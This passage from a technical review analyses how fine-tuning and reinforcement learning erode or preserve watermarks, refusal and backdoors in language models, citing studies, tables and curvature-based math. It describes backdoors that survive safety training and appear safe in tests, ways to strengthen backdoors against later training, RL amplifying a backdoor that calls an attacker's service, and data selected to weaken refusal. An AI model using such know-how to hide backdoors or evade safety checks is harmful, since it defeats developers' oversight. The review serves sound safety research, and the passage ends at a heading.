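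A backdoor that the team wrote into the weights by direct editing does not fit this pattern neatly. It started at only 53% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 49% in Llama 3.2 1B, but after both rounds of fine-tuning it was at 52% and 55%. Without measuring its gradients, we cannot tell whether alignment or something else about the edit protected it.

### Ordinary text trains a watermark away

For watermarks, the form of the loss already shows which way the new data push. Fine-tuning moves the model's probability for each token towards that token's frequency in the data. Averaged over many examples with the same preceding text, the slope of the loss in the model's score for token v is

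p_model(v) − p_data(v)

If a watermarked model gives green tokens a total probability of 35%, but they make up 25% of ordinary text, each step of training on ordinary text lowers the scores of the green tokens as a group. The reductions get smaller as the excess shrinks.

Gloaguen and colleagues further trained watermarked versions of Llama 2 7B on either OpenWebText, a broad collection of web pages, or OpenMathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. They then measured the true positive rate of watermark detection on news-style text at a false positive rate of 5%.

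| Watermark and training method | Web text, 500 steps | Web text, 2,500 steps | Mathematics, 500 steps | Mathematics, 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled KGW, full fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Distilled KGW, LoRA | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GaussMark, full fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Unremovable, full fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Unremovable, LoRA | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

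Web text did more damage than mathematics in every row, although a single mathematics example could be four times as long as a passage of web text. The team had also distilled the KGW watermark on web text, so fine-tuning on it reached the same inputs on which the model had learned the watermark. Under full fine-tuning, the watermarks lost most of their signal early, even though the learning rate was still rising throughout the first 500 steps. This is consistent with a push against the watermark that weakens as the excess of green tokens shrinks. With LoRA on web text the decline was more gradual, and Unremovable lost most of its signal after step 500. Mathematics is a distant domain, but 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on it still cut the distilled watermark's TPR on news from 0.99 to 0.55.

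Moving the watermark to other weights did not protect it from fine-tuning on web text. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked model until the watermark was gone and identified the weights whose changes had removed it. They then distilled the watermark again, into the remaining weights only. After 500 steps on web text, the TPR was 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version. The change did help on mathematics, where the TPR was 0.87 compared with 0.75.

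Training on new data can weaken a property without changing the weights that hold it. LoRA cannot change the extra layer that holds the Unremovable watermark's noise, yet the watermark's TPR fell from 0.98 to 0.62 over 2,500 steps of LoRA training on web text. Presumably the rest of the model learned to compensate for the noise.

The watermark signal fades fastest in the domain of the new data. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the mathematics-tuned models on answers to mathematics problems, none of the watermarks was durable. But watermarks are harder to detect in such answers even without fine-tuning, because a correct solution leaves the model little choice of wording.

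Bakshi and colleagues found a similar gap with less constrained text. They fine-tuned watermarked models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and measured the TPR at an FPR of 1%. OpenStamp had a TPR of 1.00 on news and 0.70 on answers to new instructions, while GaussMark had 0.78 and 0.30. The distilled watermark had the widest gap, with 0.09 on the answers. OpenStamp and Unremovable both had about 0.70 on the answers, so such text can carry a detectable watermark. Some of the distilled watermark's gap may have existed before fine-tuning, because a watermark distilled on web pages may not carry over fully to a format the model had not yet learned.

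OpenStamp also held up best when Bakshi and colleagues simulated an adversary by fine-tuning with LoRA on web text, but all the watermarks they tested declined over 2,500 steps. OpenStamp's detector may explain part of its lead. The detector compares how probable a text is under the watermarked model and under the original, which uses more information than a count of green tokens. The same kind of detector also improved results for the other watermarks.

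*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) shows why a watermark's initial strength and its rate of decay should be measured separately. The method strengthens GaussMark by rewarding the model for text in which the mark is easy to detect. Before any further training, at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 98% of watermarked news-style texts from Llama 2 7B, compared with 71% for GaussMark and 58% for a distilled watermark. During LoRA training on web text, MarkTune's signal faded no faster than the other two, and it was still detectable after 1,500 steps largely because it had started stronger.

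### Harmless data and refusal

In 2023, developers knew that training on harmful answers could remove a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that harmless data could weaken them too. They fine-tuned two chat models for one pass on Alpaca, an instruction dataset, then gave them 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The share with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Training on Dolly, another instruction dataset, raised it to 23.9% and 12.1% respectively. Explicitly harmful data raised the share far faster, as the first-order account would predict. With that data, the Llama model reached 50% after five steps at a higher learning rate.

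Training on Alpaca changes the weights that refusal depends on, even though the dataset contains no harmful requests. Its examples are instructions, as harmful requests are, and each one trains the model to start answering at once. Mixing examples of refusal into the new data should counteract this. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

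Luxi He and colleagues looked for the harmless examples that most weaken safety training. They ranked the examples in the Alpaca dataset by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful answers, minus their similarity to those of refusals of the same requests. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on the 100 highest-ranked examples made it comply fully with 66.5% of harmful requests. The rate was 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples and 65.8% after fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful ones. Many of the highest-ranked examples were lists or mathematics problems.

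The subtraction was essential. When the team ranked examples only by their resemblance to harmful answers, the 100 lowest-ranked examples did slightly more damage than the 100 highest-ranked, at 53% against 47%. With the subtraction, the figure for the lowest-ranked examples fell to 3.8%. A harmful answer and a refusal have much in common when they respond to the same request, so their gradients probably do too. Subtracting one gradient from the other leaves mainly the difference between complying and refusing, which is what matters for the property.

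Reddy and colleagues applied the idea to a full training collection, Tulu 3, with 939,343 examples. They removed the fifth whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers, then trained three models of between one and two billion weights on the rest. They tested the models on harmful requests with added text optimised to break down refusals. Compared with training on the full collection, filtering lowered the attacks' success rate from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Using a language model to select the same number of examples for removal by their content barely helped, with rates of 47.3%, 39% and 46%. An example's content is evidently a poor guide to its effect on refusal. Gradients are a better guide, but most of the attacks that had worked still worked after the filtering.

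The same team examined models that had learned to write insecure code and had then begun to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In a fine-tuned Mistral model, the gradient of an insecure example was closer to those of the harmful answers than the gradient of a secure example was in 86.5% of random pairs, where chance would give 50%. In a Qwen model, this was true of 60.4% of pairs. Training data can therefore have a gradient similar to that of a harmful answer on an unrelated subject. The team took these measurements after the insecure training, however, so they are weaker evidence that gradients could have predicted the change.

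Newer work has found a limit to the gradient explanation. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with refusal. This did less damage than fine-tuning on the most conflicting examples, but the models still complied with more than 52% of harmful requests. The paper concludes that conflict affects how severe the damage is but is not necessary for it, because general drift of the weights is enough. The rate is far above the 3.8% that He and colleagues measured for their lowest-ranked examples. The two studies used different harmfulness tests, which may explain some of the difference but hardly all of it.

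The effect also depends on the type of data, but not reliably. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models with LoRA, three times on each dataset. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs and Dolly in 18, each with a median rise in compliance of 22 percentage points. Data for a single narrow task mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Otherwise identical runs with different random seeds typically differed by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26, so a single run is weak evidence of any dataset's effect.

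Other studies found mathematics more damaging. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful data did. Earlier, He et al. found random mathematics problems more damaging than random general instructions. But mathematics was consistently less damaging in the watermark tests, possibly because worked solutions are worded very differently from news but still train the model to comply with requests.

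Some refusals are also more fragile than others, whatever the new data contain. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) tracked individual harmful requests that a model had learned to refuse. The model lost about twice as many refusals when fine-tuned on film reviews with 10% or 20% harmful examples mixed in as when fine-tuned on the reviews alone, but many of the same refusals disappeared in all three cases. The overlap was also substantial when the new task was mathematics or news classification. The refusals lost most often were those most sensitive to changes in the weights.

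### Reach and drift

The rule that later data change what they reach holds in one direction for all three properties. Web text weakens watermarks, everyday instructions weaken refusal, and training on a task whose gradient is aligned with a backdoor preserves the backdoor. The evidence is strongest for watermarks, because it follows from the loss that training on ordinary text works against the excess of green tokens, and the damage is greatest in the domain of the new data. For refusal, gradients can be used to identify the more damaging examples before training, but removing those examples prevents only part of the damage.

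Further training can weaken watermarks, backdoors and refusal even when the new data do not directly involve them. Training on mathematics weakened watermarks on news text, and training on mathematics and Python weakened a backdoor even though the data did not contain its trigger. Refusal declined even when researchers chose the least conflicting examples they could find. In each case the weights moved far enough to disturb a property that the new data did not obviously oppose, which the first-order term cannot explain without curvature.

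"Reach" must also be measured before fine-tuning, or it becomes a label for whatever did damage. He et al. and Reddy et al. measured it this way for refusal, and the backdoor study did so at the embeddings. For watermarks, the case rests on the form of the loss and on comparisons between domains. A firmer test would measure the inner product at the weights for all three properties in one model, then fine-tune the model and compare how much of each property was lost with what the inner products predicted. It would also have to vary the training method. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which pushes the model towards exact tokens in the data, whereas reinforcement learning reinforces answers the model already gives.

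## Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Developers often adapt a model in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with reinforcement learning (RL). Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that RL damages embedded properties less than SFT does, though few of them compare the two under the same conditions.

### How each kind of training moves a token

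SFT pulls the model's probability for each token towards that token's frequency in the training data. The usual kind of RL, called policy gradient, instead changes the score for a token v, at a given point in an answer, in proportion to

p_model(v) [Q(v) − V]

where Q(v) is the average reward of the answers that continue with v, and V is the average reward of all the model's answers from that point. RL has no reference text to pull the model towards. It favours a token only if answers that continue with it score above the model's own average.

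This should matter a great deal for a text watermark. SFT on ordinary text reduces the excess of green tokens, but RL doesn't push them up or down as long as green and red tokens lead to equally good answers. Suppose green tokens have a total probability of 35%, and answers are correct 50% of the time when they continue with a green token and 60% of the time when they continue with a red one. Then V is 56.5%, and RL pushes the green tokens down too. The secret key picks green tokens without regard to meaning, so a gap like this should be rare in prose. It may be more common in mathematics and code, where the watermark can make the model write a wrong symbol.

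The formulas are less useful for predicting what happens to backdoors and refusals, because ordinary tasks contain neither the trigger nor harmful requests. Training on these tasks can affect backdoors and refusals only indirectly, and only experiments can show how large the effect is.

### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

Hubinger and colleagues made this question prominent with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which they trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive SFT, RL from human feedback (RLHF, in which the reward reflects human preferences) and adversarial training, which targets the unsafe behaviour itself. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests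 while the backdoor remained.

Some of these backdoors made the model write vulnerable code. According to Zhan and colleagues, these backdoors stayed active under RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and in one configuration the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after the RL. Hubinger and colleagues considered both noise and improved capability as explanations for the increase.

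Simpler backdoors have proved much easier to remove. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tested two whose triggers were not aligned with the ordinary task. After SFT on mathematics and Python, their persistence fell below 30% in every model and often to zero in the larger ones. *Sleeper Agents* used different backdoors and different later training, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But the survival of its backdoors does not show that backdoors in general withstand further training.

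### One backdoor through both stages

Zhan and colleagues tracked their credential-stealing backdoor through SFT and then RL, in coding agents built on models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The SFT stage used 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of clean, successful work. The RL stage lasted 150 steps. Each agent attempted each programming task four times, and training favoured the attempts that scored higher than the others. An attempt earned full reward for fixing the problem and partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one.

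The table gives the ASR for the original backdoor and for a version that the team had strengthened before release.

| Model | Original, at release | Original, after SFT | Original, after RL | Strengthened, after SFT | Strengthened, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so one percentage point is one input. RL changed none of these rates by more than two points. But when the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the agent's work, the original backdoor's rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during RL. The team leaves open what causes such increases and whether they would recur. Zhan and colleagues report that *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025), another study of agents with inherited backdoors, also found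 that RL improved performance on clean tasks and left the ASR essentially unchanged.

SFT removed most of the original backdoor and RL removed almost none of it, but the RL stage could change the weights far less. Its learning rate was at most one hundredth of SFT's, and it made a twentieth as many updates. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate that RL could move the weights at most 1/2,000 as far. RL also had little effect on benchmark performance. Out of 300 tasks, the 7B agent went from solving 20 to solving 27, the 3B agent stayed at 20, and the 30B agent fell from 16 to 14.

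RL also always came after SFT, so it acted only on whatever part of the backdoor had already survived 3,000 supervised updates. More SFT is therefore a fairer comparison. Another 3,100 supervised updates on the same data lowered the 7B agent's ASR only from 20% to 17%, not much more than RL did. Supervised training on 4,871 records the agent had never seen then lowered it to 2%. Those records came from failed attempts, so their novelty may not be the only reason for the drop. Still, SFT on new data continued to remove the backdoor, whereas RL on new tasks did not. The experiment cannot show whether the type of training or the small size of the RL updates explains this difference.

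### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues link survival through SFT to two features of the released model. One is the strength of the backdoor,

S = −ln(Lₚ + ε)

where Lₚ is the property loss and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The other is its gradient compatibility with the new data,

C = (gₚ · g_new) / ‖gₚ‖

which is the inner product from the first-order account of further training, divided by the length of the backdoor's gradient. A positive C means that a small step on the new data initially strengthens the backdoor.

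Among variants of the 7B model with C close to zero, the ASR after SFT ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, the ASR generally rose with C, though not at every step. These comparisons used an earlier data split, in which the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped. Backdoors survived better under that split. The original backdoor kept an ASR of 40% on the 7B model, twice the figure in the table.

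The strengthened backdoors had higher values of both factors. On the 7B model, S rose from 10.9 to 14.3 and C from −0.079 to +0.016, and the ASR after SFT was 74% instead of 20%. Before SFT, even the backdoor with an S of 10.9 had a loss of about 0.00002 and an ASR of 100%. A developer who knew the trigger and tested the released model therefore could not tell how much stronger one backdoor was than another.

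The two factors are less useful for comparing models of different sizes. The strengthened 30B model had higher values than the 7B model on both (16.1 and +0.024) but kept only half the ASR. The 30B model was also unusual because inserting the original backdoor had cut the number of benchmark tasks it could solve from 101 to 20.

### A backdoor that earns reward

RL can also make a backdoor much stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a tendency in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-8B to consult an outside service controlled by an attacker. Before RL, the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases. The service returned correct answers, so consulting it earned more reward than the models' own attempts. During RL on clean data, the rate on the training tasks rose to about 98% for Haiku and nearly 100% for Qwen. On unfamiliar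 questions, it reached 13% and about 20%, respectively. When the team tied the behaviour to a trigger phrase, the rates on unfamiliar questions with the trigger reached about 73% and 30%.

A result by Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, shows how so rare a behaviour can take over. They work out where RL ends if it runs to its optimum with a penalty for departing from the original model. Each way of answering, r, then has the probability

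p*(r) ∝ p₀(r) exp(g(r)/β)

where p₀(r) is its original probability, g(r) its chance of success and β the weight of the penalty. Take β = 0.04, the value that Lai and colleagues used for Qwen, and suppose that one behaviour succeeds 40 percentage points more often than the alternatives. The formula multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a probability of 0.1% becomes 96%. A behaviour that succeeds exactly as often as the alternatives stays at 0.1%, and one that succeeds less often all but disappears.

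The formula describes only the end point of training, but a model has to produce a behaviour before RL can reward it. This probably explains why a weaker version of the Qwen backdoor, planted with fewer examples, did not grow in 600 steps of the same training. It may also explain why the rate on training tasks stayed at zero for the first 144 steps of the successful run.

On this account, what happens to a backdoor under RL depends on how its behaviour affects the reward. Lai and colleagues expect behaviours unrelated to reward not to grow and behaviours that reduce it to fade, but they tested neither case. The credential theft that Zhan and colleagues studied fits the first expectation, because its trigger was not part of the training tasks and stealing credentials earned no reward in them.

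### A mark on data and a mark on a model

The evidence on watermarks is thinner and concerns a different kind of mark from the green list. *SLIM* (Wu and Cao, 2026) marks training data so that writers can later check whether someone trained a model on their text. The writer adds to the data several versions of a passage whose openings mean the same thing but whose continuations differ. A model trained on these versions becomes unusually erratic where the continuations begin, and a statistical test on repeated replies can detect this.

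Wu and Cao marked three passages, trained a model on them and then trained it further in three ways. The scores below compare the model with its unmarked base. A more negative score means a stronger mark, and the cut-off for detection is −40.

| Passage | Before further training | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −141 | −128 | −52 | −135 |
| 2 | −153 | −65 | −48 | −158 |
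| 3 | −90 | −51 | −46 | −103 |

Both kinds of supervised fine-tuning, full and LoRA, weakened every mark, while RLHF weakened one slightly and left the other two a little stronger. But the supervised fine-tuning used 200,000 more research abstracts, the same kind of text as the marked passages, and RLHF used a general collection of preference judgements. Since new data do most damage to a property when they resemble the inputs it depends on, the difference in data alone could explain this result. LoRA also did more damage than full fine-tuning, the reverse of what Gloaguen and colleagues found for text watermarks.

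*SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) marks the model itself. The owner creates a secret second vocabulary, with a random internal code for every token, and trains the model to understand text written in it. To check a suspect model, the owner feeds it a question in the secret codes and looks for a reply chosen in advance. The check requires access to the layer that turns tokens into numbers, which a service that accepts only text would not provide.

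The team put a marked model through safety training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from stored pairs of better and worse answers. The quality of its replies to questions in the secret vocabulary stayed largely stable. But the mark was hard to remove with any ordinary training. After SFT on each of nine datasets, the agreed reply still appeared in 100% of tests. Because SFT left that score at its maximum, the test cannot show whether another kind of training is gentler on the mark. DPO is also a poor stand-in for RL here, because the model does not learn from its own fresh attempts.

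### Refusal after training on mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues studied RL in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. They trained some models this way on mathematics, took others from earlier projects, and tested all of them on five sets of harmful requests. On average, the share of harmful answers was 3 percentage points lower after RL and 25 points higher after SFT.

The average makes RL look safer than it was for models that had refusals to lose. It includes Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was not a chat model and gave harmful answers to 63% of the largest set of requests before RL. That rate fell to 53% or 38%, depending on the version of RL. The models already trained to follow instructions tell more about refusal. These are their rates on the same 1,000 requests:

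| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The 32B model's rise of almost 6 points is larger than chance would usually produce with 1,000 requests, although its rate moved by no more than 2.5 points in either direction on the four smaller sets. RL did much less damage than SFT in this comparison but was not harmless. The comparison is uneven because other groups built the two supervised models with their own data. The scores also measure harmful content, which a model can avoid without refusing, for example by giving a useless answer.

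Other supervised datasets have done comparable damage. In one comparison in *RefusalGuard*, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 61% to 66% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a broad collection of instructions.

Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that RL can leave safety untouched. At the optimum described earlier, the change in a model's average safety on a given request is

Cov(s, w) / E[w]

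where s is the safety of each possible way of answering, w is exp(g/β), and the original model supplies the probabilities. If safe answers are no more and no less likely to succeed than unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and so is the change. But the formula treats each request separately. It leaves out the possibility that training on one request changes the answer to another, which is how harmless data weaken refusal in the first place. The proof therefore does not rule out damage of that kind, and the 32B model may be an example of it.

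The paper's fallback bound, for cases where safety and success are related, is also loose. If a model solves half its problems and RL raises that to all of them by keeping only its correct answers, the bound allows safety to change by as much as 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Does reinforcement learning simply move the model less?

A candidate explanation for the milder effect of RL comes from research on forgetting in general. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that a model trained on its own outputs stays closer to its original behaviour. They measure the distance between two models' answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

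KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]

where q(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a terse style 40% of the time, correctly in a chatty style 10% of the time, and wrongly 50% of the time. If training keeps only the correct answers in their existing ratio, the model becomes 80% terse and 20% chatty, and its divergence from the original is ln 2, or 0.69. SFT on correct chatty answers also produces a model that is always correct, but its divergence is ln 10, or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, policy-gradient RL ends at the fully correct solution closest to the original model, among those the model can represent.

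They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested it on unrelated skills such as common-sense reasoning and programming. At equal performance on the new task, RL caused much less forgetting than SFT. The divergence measured on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image classifier that the team could train to completion, it accounted for 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%.

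The source of the answers mattered more than the training algorithm. Training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved old skills about as well as full RL. SimPO, a preference method that uses stored answers like DPO, behaved like SFT. In the image classifier, SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than RL.

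Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusal, backdoors or watermarks. In later comparisons, neither Zhan and colleagues nor Wu and Cao related the losses they measured to the divergence. The divergence on a new task may not predict whether a backdoor survives, because it compares answers to clean inputs, and two models can agree on all of those while only one responds to the trigger. Similarly, divergence on mathematics problems may not predict whether refusal survives.

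A simpler possible explanation for backdoors is that they survived RL in the coding agents because the updates were tiny. Training a backdoored agent on its own successful attempts, with the same learning rate and number of updates as the supervised stage, would show which explanation is right. If the backdoor survived, that would mean training on the agent's own answers protects it.

A text watermark fits the explanation better, because it shapes nearly every answer the model gives. If the model lost its excess of green tokens, its answers would differ from the original model's, so training that stays close to those answers should preserve most of the watermark. The marks in *SLIM* and *SAME* don't test this prediction, because both depend on how the model responds to particular inputs.

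## Curvature: why small changes can do large damage

Further training can weaken a property even when the new data's gradient does not oppose it, because the damage also depends on curvature, which measures how sensitive the property is to changes in the weights.

### The same distance at a hundred times the cost

Training that embeds a property usually ends near a minimum of the property loss Lₚ, where the slope is close to zero. A small change Δθ in the weights then raises the loss by approximately

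Lₚ(θ₀ + Δθ) − Lₚ(θ₀) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

The eigenvectors of the Hessian H are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and each has an eigenvalue λ, the curvature in that direction. Moving a distance d along an eigenvector raises the loss by ½λd².

Suppose a model refuses a request with a probability of 99%, which is a property loss of 0.01, and fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 0.1. In a direction with a curvature of 2, the loss rises by 0.01 and the probability of refusal falls to 98%. In a direction with a curvature of 200, the same move raises the loss by 1 and the probability falls to 36%. A move that is only partly along the sharp direction can also do harm. If its component in that direction is a tenth of its length and the rest lies in directions with a curvature of 2, the two parts raise the loss by about the same amount.

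Researchers often use the Fisher information matrix F in place of the Hessian H. F is the average outer product of the gradient of the model's log-probability with itself, so computing it requires only first derivatives. When the property loss is the KL divergence from the released model's answers, F and H are equal at the released weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* estimates such a matrix from harmful requests paired with refusals. It attributes the loss of refusals to the combination of how sharp the leading directions are and how far fine-tuning moves along them.

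If a property has only a few sharp directions, a random change should almost always miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculate that a random update of length η to a model with n weights does an expected damage of

η² Tr(F) / 2n

where Tr(F), the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues. In a model with 3 billion weights and 1,000 sharp directions, a random update would put about one three-millionth of its squared length into those directions. Fine-tuning damages refusal far too often for its updates to be random in this sense. One reason is that the gradients of some harmless examples overlap with those of harmful answers from the first step. Springer and colleagues propose a second reason, which applies even to tasks that start with no overlap.

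### A path that bends into the sharp directions

Their argument has three conditions. Safety depends on a few directions with high curvature, the gradient of the new task is almost perpendicular to those directions at the start, and the curvature of the new task's own loss turns the path towards them. Let g be the gradient of the new task at the released weights and ∇g its Hessian. If the steps are very small, the weights move by

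θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −t g + ½t² (∇g) g

where t is the training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The first term is motion in a straight line and the second is the bend. When g avoids the sharp directions, only the second term can enter them, so the distance travelled along them grows as t². Damage grows as the square of that distance, or t⁴. Twice the training time then does sixteen times the damage.

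A model with two weights, x and y, shows how this works. Let the safety loss be 100y², which has a curvature of 200 in y and none in x, and let the loss on the new task be −x + 0.1xy. Both weights start at zero. While x is zero, changing y doesn't affect the new task's loss, so training moves only x at first. Once x is positive, lowering y also reduces that loss, so training starts to lower y too.

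| Training time | Distance moved in x | Distance moved in y | Rise in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 4.0 |

A defence that removes the harmful component from the first gradient would remove nothing here, because that gradient has no harmful component. Springer and colleagues conclude that such defences work only temporarily unless they keep updating the directions they protect.

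Damage from bending grows as t⁴, so its onset is delayed and can look sudden. Direct overlap does more damage when t is small. If a task's gradient points partly along a sharp direction, the weights move along that direction in proportion to t, and the damage grows as t².

### Where the proof falls short

The formal version of the law counts curvature twice. In the informal version, γ measures how strongly the path bends towards the sharp directions, and the damage is of order λγ²t⁴, where λ is the smallest curvature among those directions. The formal definition of γ already includes the square root of the Fisher matrix, and therefore √λ, so the proof arrives at γ²t⁴. But the formal result is still written as λγ²t⁴.

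In the example, γ is 0.1 under the informal definition and 1.41 under the formal one. The damage at t = 1 is λγ²/8 with the first value and γ²/8 with the second, and both equal 0.25. Using the formal γ in the first formula would give 50. The slip does not change the fourth power, but it would mislead anyone who used the formula to compare models with different curvatures.

A second gap is more serious. The quadratic approximation has an error of the order of the cube of the total distance moved, and that distance grows in proportion to t. The proof therefore has to subtract an error of order t³ from damage of order t⁴. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴, so the proof may not guarantee any damage early in training, when the law is supposed to hold.

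A small change to the example shows that the law can fail. Let the safety loss be 100(y + 0.05x²)². Its curvature at the start is the same as before, so all three conditions still hold, but the safe region is now a curved valley that bends the same way as the path. At t = 2 the safety loss has risen by about 0.0004 instead of 4. An appendix to the paper covers sharp directions that turn during training, but its result assumes that the bend in the path outweighs the turning. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under their conditions. Their argument supports the weaker conclusion that bending can cause damage that the first gradient doesn't show.

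The theorems also assume that the released model gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers for every safety skill, which no real model is likely to do. Without this assumption, the slope of the property loss may not be zero, and fine-tuning could improve safety. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption, that the damage is at least as large as the quadratic formula predicts, apart from the cubic error. This doesn't require a perfect model, but it assumes most of what the stronger assumption was used to prove.

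### Testing the theory on two small models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Another language model rated the models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 1.24 and Llama 1.11.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
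| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca instructions chosen by gradient | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky advice on money | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Wrong or poor medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

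Llama's harmfulness score did not rise after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics, although the paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. The same mathematics problems raised Qwen's score to well above 3, so the effect of a dataset depends heavily on the model.

To test whether safety has only a few sharp directions, the team computed gradients on 100 safe replies and compressed the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. A few large eigenvalues dominated in every layer. This supports the first condition, but less strongly than it seems to. If each reply contributes one gradient, any model would produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so only the steep decline among those 100 is informative.

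The team then calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model,

Δwᵀ F Δw

where Δw is the compressed change in a weight matrix. Apart from the missing factor of one half, this is the quadratic approximation. After full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the explicitly harmful answers than for the three harmless datasets. It did not clearly single out the Alpaca instructions chosen by gradient, although these made both models about as harmful as the medical advice did. The team suggests that the compression added too much noise or that the Alpaca examples were too varied.

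With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weights, so that a Fisher matrix computed beforehand no longer fits, or it may make the bending of the path matter more than the overlap. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives some reason to doubt the first, because it found that the loss on harmful content kept much the same shape after fine-tuning on a new task. Its evidence seems to come from LoRA too, since it leaves full fine-tuning to future work.

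The overlap score also requires the finished weights, so a developer can compute it before testing the model for harm, but not before training. Predicting the damage before training would require γ, which depends on the Hessian of the new task, and Springer and colleagues consider that too computationally demanding. They measured neither γ nor the growth of damage over time, so the fourth-power law remains untested. A test would have to keep the learning rate constant. Many training runs start by raising it steadily from zero, and during that period the distance covered grows as the square of the number of steps, even on a straight path. Damage along a straight path with direct overlap would therefore grow as the fourth power of the number of steps, even though the path never bends.

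### Backdoors in flat regions

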